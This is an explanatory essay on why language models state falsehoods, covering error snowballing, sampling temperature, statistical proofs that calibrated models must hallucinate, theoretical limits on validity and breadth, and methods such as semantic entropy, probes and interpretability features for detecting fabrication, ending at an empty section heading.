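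In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how much one unsupported claim in a long factual answer raises the chance that the next is unsupported too. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, that chance was 1.08 times as high after an unsupported claim as after a sound one. In a model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as high. Larger models still got more right overall, so the result is less bad than the paper's title suggests. From the smallest model to the 8-billion-weight one, the chance of an unsupported claim fell from 74% to 29% after a sound claim, and from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported one.

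Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty rises when it starts an unsupported claim, then halves within one token. That makes sense in the Marlow example, where "June" is hard to predict but the comma after it is easy.

The false text can also come from a user or another program. *PHRBench* (2026) added true or false background statements to 460 questions in science and programming and tested 18 models. Accuracy was on average 7.7 points lower with the false statements than with the true ones, though some of that gap may be because the true statements helped. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models seldom both corrected the false premise and reached the right answer. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models took a multiple-choice science test, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

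### What sampling settings can change

If the program picks "June" by chance, it seems natural to blame chance for the error and switch it off. The main control is temperature, written τ. The network first gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities, as *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) sets out:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. At τ = 0 it always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. In the constructed example, greedy decoding makes the answer about Curie right every time instead of 98 times in 100. For Marlow, the program now always outputs "June", which is right 9% of the time if the probabilities are well calibrated, compared with 8.3% for sampling. Seeing the same invented month every time may even make the answer look reliable to the user.

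Two other common settings limit which tokens the model can choose. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 90%, nucleus sampling would rule out Antarctica as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace but keep eleven of Marlow's twelve months.

These settings made a real difference to older base models. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had a model with 530 billion weights continue factual sentences, and measured what share of the names in its text did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The share was 33.30% with nucleus sampling and 20.85% with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding produced text that got stuck repeating itself in about 16% of cases, compared with 0.13% for nucleus sampling.

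Temperature has only a small effect in recent models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, and the share of complete answers from four open models changed by less than half a percentage point. For questions about supplied documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 test combinations, usually by a couple of points at most, and that it could increase fabrication in most models. Zhang and colleagues had also seen no improvement in snowballing at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Users of some leading models have little control over temperature anyway. *HalluHard* (2026) notes that the GPT models it tested had no temperature setting, and that Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0.

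One likely reason is that post-training concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so changing the temperature has less effect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding, and no model answered more than 58% correctly. They then took wrong answers that the post-trained models had given a probability of at least 95% and sampled each question ten more times at a temperature of 0.7. The same false name kept coming back in 68.4% of these cases, which suggests that in errors like these the most likely token is itself wrong.

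Changing how the program picks tokens can help if it has better information. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer, and adjusted the weaker model's probabilities wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, but it requires running a second, better model at every step.

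## Must a model trained to predict text state some falsehoods?

The model had to guess Edith Marlow's birth month because the training text contained almost nothing about her. Two papers, from 2023 and 2025, generalize this case. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that fits its training text well must state some falsehoods, even if every sentence in that text is true. Simple counts from the text give a rough estimate of how many.

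The earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), begins with the difference between predicting text and writing it. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a whole sentence of this sort made up by a program, naming a person, a day and a restaurant, will almost certainly be false. A good predictor has to give such sentences some probability, so a chatbot that samples from it will sometimes state them as fact.

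Kalai and Vempala call facts like this, and birthdays, arbitrary because no rule determines them, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Systematic facts, such as 17 being less than 252,395, follow a rule that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave a more general proof that also covers users' questions and the answer "I don't know".

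### Writing is harder than checking

The 2025 proof compares writing with an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. It divides all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A program called a classifier must label each response it is given as valid or false. Half of its test examples come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be entirely true, and the other half are picked at random from E.

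Any language model can act as this classifier, because it already gives every response a probability. The rule is to accept a response if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model labels wrongly.
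- |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors. This is usually small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces responses from above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those same responses occur in the training text.

A model that has no information about Marlow's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It labels all the false examples correctly and all the true ones wrongly, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

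The general proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a false response, the model gives that response a probability above 1/|E|. The response makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

If the classifier rejects true responses, then the model gives some of the responses in the training text a low probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability responses about as often as they appear in the training text. At most |V| of these responses are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of its low-probability output must be errors.

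### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound allows a model to state no falsehoods if its δ is large. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. If the training text always gives a date, that answer makes up all of the model's output and none of the text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining pushes a model away from this. Let A be the set of responses above the threshold, and suppose they make up 60% of the model's output but only 50% of the training text. Now multiply the probabilities of everything in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. At s = 1, the average loss L changes at the rate

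dL/ds = q(A) − p(A)

where q(A) is the share of A in the model's output and p(A) its share in the training text. Here the rate is 0.1, so a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. Apart from its sign, this rate is exactly δ. As long as δ is not zero, there is therefore a simple way to improve the model's predictions, and training should find it if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

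This argument describes what training tends to do and does not guarantee a small δ in any particular model. It is consistent with OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that these tests measured a different kind of calibration from the one in their proof. A small δ also doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero.

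### Facts that appear only once

Using the bound requires knowing how often the classifier fails. If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training text, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the true answer, so the mathematics is the same as if that answer were chosen at random after training. The classifier therefore does no better than a coin toss on such facts. This means errᵢᵢᵥ is at least half the probability that a new example involves a missing fact, and twice errᵢᵢᵥ is at least the full probability.

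Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, 30 of which belong to species she has seen only once, Turing's estimate is that the next bird has a 3% chance of belonging to a new species. To see why, we can compare each bird in her records with the other 999. Exactly 30 of the 1,000 birds belong to a species that doesn't appear among the others.

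The equivalent figure for a language model is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays, six of them Marie Curie's, two Albert Einstein's, and one each for two obscure people. Half of the four birthdays appear only once, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues are less careful in their introduction, where they refer to 20% of birthday facts.

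For arbitrary facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, and the term with N allows for luck in which facts the training data happen to include. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.55%. With 100 million training examples the third is 1.46%, so the error rate is at least 18.0% minus δ. The result depends heavily on N:

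| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

A negative bound is useless because an error rate can't be negative. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. With fewer than about 8,000, it is useless even if every fact appears only once. The proof has to allow for a lot of luck when there are few examples, so a useless bound doesn't mean that a small training set is safe.

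The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training data and picks a random answer about any other fact. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

These rates are averages that weight each question by how often it appears in the training text, where famous people come up frequently. Someone who asks only about obscure botanists will see far more errors.

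More data may not help much. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Public meeting notes, for instance, contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theory lets researchers estimate hallucination from simple counts if the model is well calibrated. But outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data to make those counts.

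The theory doesn't explain every kind of fabrication. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet Kalai and Vempala conclude that they are not statistically necessary. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so references are rarely singletons. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document the user has supplied, because the model can check its answer against it.

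### Does the theory hold in experiments?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the 2023 version of the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. The first models tested were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

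This agrees with the theory, although the error rate was only about half the singleton rate. The theory subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate to get the minimum error rate, and miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. But bigram models are a weak test of the theory. They can produce a false record only by joining parts of true ones, which they do because they use only the previous item to predict the next. Miao and Kearns report that models that look further back hallucinate less, so some of these errors come from the limits of the model.

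They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on up to 10,000 artificial biographies, and report that lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They also tried to make the models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples, so that the models became overconfident about them. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. This is consistent with the theory, because a larger δ lowers the minimum.

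The 40% reduction is unlikely to carry over to chatbots. Most chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, and in the two GPT-2 models late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. More importantly, Miao and Kearns counted hallucinations in text that the models generated without being asked a question. An overconfident model makes fewer mistakes in such text because it keeps returning to the facts it learned best, but a question about Edith Marlow requires facts about her, which it may not have learned well. When the researchers asked the small T5 model for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the change, while ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

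Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two reviewers, so an independent test on larger models would be valuable.

### Causes other than rare facts

Anything that makes it hard to tell valid responses from errors raises errᵢᵢᵥ, and Kalai and colleagues describe several causes besides singletons.

The first is a model too weak for its task. Their example is a trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both, so the model treats the two sentences identically and gets at least half of its completions wrong, however much text it trains on. They put the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same category, since a reasoning model counts them correctly.

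Models also state falsehoods because they copy errors from their training text. The proof does not cover this cause, since it assumes that the text is true. Later training removes some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Models also make mistakes on unfamiliar questions. Some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training text. A more common question might ask which of the two materials is heavier, and a model that follows this familiar pattern will say lead.

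Finally, some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If a user asks a model to decrypt a message without the key, no amount of training text will help, and the only sensible answer is "I don't know".

### Is next-word prediction to blame?

Kalai and colleagues reject next-word prediction as the basic cause of hallucination. The common explanation is that a language model only predicts the next word, so it can begin a sentence that it has no way to finish truthfully. But their proof does not depend on the order in which a model writes its words, and they note that people also speak one word at a time.

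Kalai and Vempala give the mathematical reason. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so

ln P(document) = Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Training a model to predict each next token is therefore the same as training it to give high probability to whole documents. A program that wrote complete sentences in a single step would still have to divide its probability among 365 possible birthdays for Marlow.

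This argument leaves out the limits of computation, as both papers acknowledge. GPT-4's snowballing errors about prime numbers showed that those limits matter in practice. Writing one token at a time causes errors of this kind in addition to those the theory predicts.

The common explanation, that models invent facts because they are trained to predict the next token, is partly right. Models do invent facts because of pretraining, but this is because it teaches them to match the distribution of text, and predicting the next token is only one way to do that. Matching text closely also makes the falsehoods plausible. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models learned from similar text with a similar objective, but hallucination was never the main problem with them because they mostly produced gibberish.

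### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, although their title contains the word "must". Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, and they describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8. It answers everything else with "I don't know". The system can avoid errors despite the bound because it is poorly calibrated as a predictor of text.

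A chatbot does not have to imitate the web, so developers can give up calibration in post-training. The proof therefore explains where fabrications come from but not why they remain in finished products. Kalai and colleagues blame that mainly on tests that reward guessing.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that is not in its training data. In the 2023 framework, a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, but any model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. To reliably avoid hallucinating, a model therefore has to stop making new statements about arbitrary facts.

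Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound shrinks as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava used only the weaker assumptions to prove a bound that does not shrink in this way. More data can still help by reducing how often the model has to innovate.

Their result is less surprising than it sounds, because the framework assumes that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A new statement is therefore unlikely to be true. These assumptions fit unseen birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can add two numbers it has never seen together. The framework also doesn't define truth independently of the source of the training data. If a model trained on samples from Wikipedia produces a true sentence that could never occur in Wikipedia,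 the sentence counts as a hallucination.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for a much stronger claim, that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the language models in a list, including every stage of each model's training, and number all the possible questions. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

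The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on factual questions such as Marlow's birthday. Xu and colleagues construct a truth that the models on their list fail to match, and nothing suggests that the facts of chemistry or history are arranged this way. They also count any difference from the single correct output as a hallucination, even when a model admits it doesn't know. By that definition, the system with the database and calculator hallucinates on almost every question. Much of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is therefore about what "hallucination" means.

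A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. It could fail only on questions longer than a million words, of which there are infinitely many, and no user would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some errors are unavoidable but argue that this cannot explain the problems people have with real models. The singleton bound is more informative because it bounds the error rate.

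### The price of never being wrong

If a model can avoid errors by saying less, how much does it have to leave out? *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a set of valid statements from a known, possibly infinite list of candidate sets, and reveals its members one at a time. The player has to produce new statements from the same set without being told whether they are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player always has a strategy that eventually stops making mistakes.

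Suppose, for example, that the secret set contains either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. The opponent has revealed 5, 8, 3 and 12. The player can safely say 13 and keep naming numbers larger than any so far without ever making a mistake. But this strategy never produces −40, even if −40 is in the set. To cover the whole set, the player would have to name numbers below 3, and the player can't prove from any finite number of examples that the set has no lowest member.

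Kleinberg and Mullainathan called this a tension between validity and breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists of candidate sets the player can't have both. Their result covers any program that writes one token at a time, which includes today's language models. They defined breadth strictly, requiring the program to be able to produce every valid statement it has not yet seen. But they found that some weaker requirements were no easier to meet. One of these lets the program miss a finite number of valid statements, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concluded that the tension is inherent under every formal definition of breadth studied up to then.

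Newer definitions of breadth give more mixed results. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) lists the valid statements in a fixed order and measures what share of them the program covers further and further down the list. By this measure, a program can eventually avoid all errors and still achieve essentially perfect breadth. But for some collections, any such program must leave arbitrarily large gaps in the list.

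Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the program keep making errors forever at a limited rate, and show that for some very large collections the permitted rate determines whether a program can succeed at all. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires the program to achieve breadth promptly. It finds that the program then needs some hallucinations to learn, though it can make them rare.

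None of these papers estimates how often a chatbot will be wrong. A chatbot also does not need breadth in the full mathematical sense, since few users would mind if it declined to give the birthdays of obscure botanists. Users lose more when it declines questions it would have answered correctly, which will happen if it can't distinguish them from the questions it would get wrong.

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a program can achieve both validity and breadth if it is shown enough false statements labelled as false. This holds for any collection of candidate sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the number game, a player who learns that 3 is in the set and 2 is not knows that the set begins at 3. Pretraining text doesn't label false statements, but human raters can do so in post-training if they recognise them.

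## Can a model tell that it is making something up?

A chatbot could decline the questions it would get wrong if something in its network distinguished them from the ones it would get right. In the constructed example, the probabilities did this, because the model gave a much higher probability to its answer for Marie Curie's birth month than to its answer for Edith Marlow's. Researchers have found such signals in real models too. They usually grade a signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5, and a perfect signal scores 1.

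### Asking the model about its answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four of Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, even on questions about popular misconceptions. It did much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, partly because it was biased against choosing "none of the above". To choose that option correctly, a model has to judge that every other answer is wrong, whereas normally it only has to find the best one.

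Chatbot users rarely supply a list of options, so the researchers had each model answer an open question and then asked it whether its own answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Without further help, P(True) was usually close to 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong. Twenty worked examples in the prompt brought it closer to the real success rate. For short answers, it improved again when the model also saw five answers it had generated to the same question. Several answers can show disagreement that a single answer would hide. Asked to name the third US president, for example, a model might answer Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

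Ideally a chatbot would decline before it had written a false answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would get it right. They generated 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The largest model learned to do this well for trivia, but the skill transferred unevenly to other tasks:

| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
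|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Such a predictor may not work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. But the predicted chance of success rose, as it should, when the researchers put a relevant document in the context.

Post-training can distort these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint two OpenAI plots that compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer options A to D with how often options given those probabilities were correct. The two match closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar distortion in one of their own models after RLHF, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. This suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the differences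 between the model's probabilities without erasing the information in them.

Both results concern particular test formats. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the question to open answers, where many wordings can have the same meaning. It found that base models are calibrated over meanings as well, even models with a billion weights or fewer. Among three versions of one model with 7 billion weights, the base model and a version trained by imitation were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained by imitation and then on preference ratings was not.

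GPT-4 still did far better than GPT-3.5. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

### Features for familiar names

For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. Researchers can analyse a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise.

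Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features worked across all four categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent song "Turquoise Submarine".

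To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them directly. They added a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the hidden state x:

x_new = x + αd

The researchers tested this on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model decline almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could produce that feature, the model declined much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The changes were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger model.

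The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. The network's attention heads carry information from one token to a later one, and certain heads retrieve facts associated with a name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name.

The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, but the features still controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have taught the chat model to refuse based on a distinction that the base model already made.

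In 2025 Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that shows which features activate or suppress others. Without the chat format, the model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The difference arises in three steps:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
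2. An unfamiliar name leaves these features active, and features for unknown names strengthen them.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The circuit they found is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

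### A familiar name without the facts

This mechanism depends on whether the model recognises a name, which is a poor test of whether it knows the fact the user wants. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

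Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. So his name was familiar enough to turn off the default refusal, although the model had no reliable memory of what he had written. Once it started to answer, the most probable title was one that suited his reputation.

If this mechanism is general, models are more likely to make things up about somewhat famous people than about complete unknowns like Edith Marlow. But Anthropic traced the circuit in only a few prompts, so its work doesn't show how often the circuit causes errors.

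Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied the same weakness more broadly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They separated hallucinations with no basis in the model's weights from those based on a learned association, such as a link between a researcher and a famous paper in his field. The second kind produced hidden states that largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them. The researchers concluded that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. Hallucinations that the detectors miss may also be the hardest for a reader to spot, because the learned association makes them plausible.

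### Asking the same question again

Users of a commercial chatbot can't inspect its hidden states, but they can repeat the question, as Shanahan and colleagues suggested. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a measurement. It focuses on confabulations, defined as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random choices made in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model might correctly name one variant of a protein in some runs and wrongly name a different variant in others.

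The method generates ten answers to a question and sorts them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which the researchers had GPT-3.5 judge. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If every answer means the same thing, SE is zero. In the constructed example, SE is 0.15 for Curie's birth month and 2.48 for Marlow's. Without the grouping, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers.

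Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. It also needs no labelled examples, so it doesn't rely on new questions resembling those in a training set. But it sometimes sorts answers wrongly. When one model gave the launch of BSkyB's digital service as 1998 in some answers and 1 October 1998 in others, the method wrongly counted the difference as a sign of confabulation.

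Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had already used repeated questions to look for invented references. They asked six models for five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model, and searched the web for each title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles by this test, and ChatGPT 59.6%.

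They then questioned each model about its own titles in new conversations, without web access. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed. In the indirect method, they asked three times who had written it and had the model compare the author lists. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because two people can agree on a false "yes" more easily than on a false description. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but the author lists it gives have no names in common.

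For GPT-4, the indirect method had an AUROC of 0.878 and the best direct question had 0.887. The indirect method worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two gave the best results for every model. Neither method was effective on the smaller models. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that looking a title up in an index would be more accurate and that their method was too expensive to be practical. But their results show that a model's answers can provide evidence against a reference it has just produced. Similarly, GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims about prime numbers when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately.

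### Falsehoods that come back unchanged

GPT-4 also invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Asked who wrote it in three separate conversations, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time, because they wrote a real book with a very similar title, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agreement between answers shows that an answer is probable under the model, but a strong association can make it probable without any memory of the book.

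Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced his method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." These include copied misconceptions and reasoning that fails in the same way each time.

Such errors are not rare. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10% to 40% of hallucinations on questions to which the model had the correct answer exceeded the paper's threshold for certainty. *HACK* (2025) measured certainty by semantic entropy and found even more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as expected, since a lower temperature makes all answers more uniform. Neither result gives the share of false answers in ordinary use.

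These signals can be of little help with some errors of reasoning. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models could answer separate questions about the relevant facts about scientists but still failed questions that depended on those facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, detectors that read hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.569 to 0.657 on the full set, and detectors based on uncertainty reached only 0.528 to 0.580. A method that could check the finished answer against complete profiles of the scientists reached 0.987. The comparison isn't like for like, because the profiles contain evidence that the other detectors lack, but it suggests that the errors were easy to recognise with the right information.

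### Current models and long answers

Much of the evidence on current commercial models concerns their stated confidence, which outsiders can test without access to the models' internals. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers 90 or higher, with an average of 98.5. If those ratings had been accurate, about two of the answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. Almost all its answers fell in this range, so a user could not have relied on the ratings to pick out the doubtful ones. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

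Other models do better on other tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always stating 50% would give 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 at its standard setting 0.117, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. On questions nobody could know the answer to, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the test's equivalent of "I don't know", even when their guesses were right much more often than that.

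*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports progress. When newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, their verdicts fitted their stated confidence better than those of older models. This may not carry over to questions like the one about Kalai's dissertation, because judging a text with its source at hand is easier than judging an answer from memory.

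Long answers are harder to check because a single biography may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the text into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. Semantic entropy picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But another method, P(True), had a slight advantage when the researchers discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most doubtful. Checking claims with semantic entropy also takes many extra queries for every paragraph.

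A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, can check an answer while the model writes it. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) mark each name or other specific item as supported or invented. A mathematical solution contains no such items, so the researchers had to score the whole answer by its most suspicious token. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that most detectors treat each step of a long chain of reasoning separately. They can therefore miss errors that snowball, because a step that follows logically from a false one may look sound by itself.

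### Does the model know, and is it lying?

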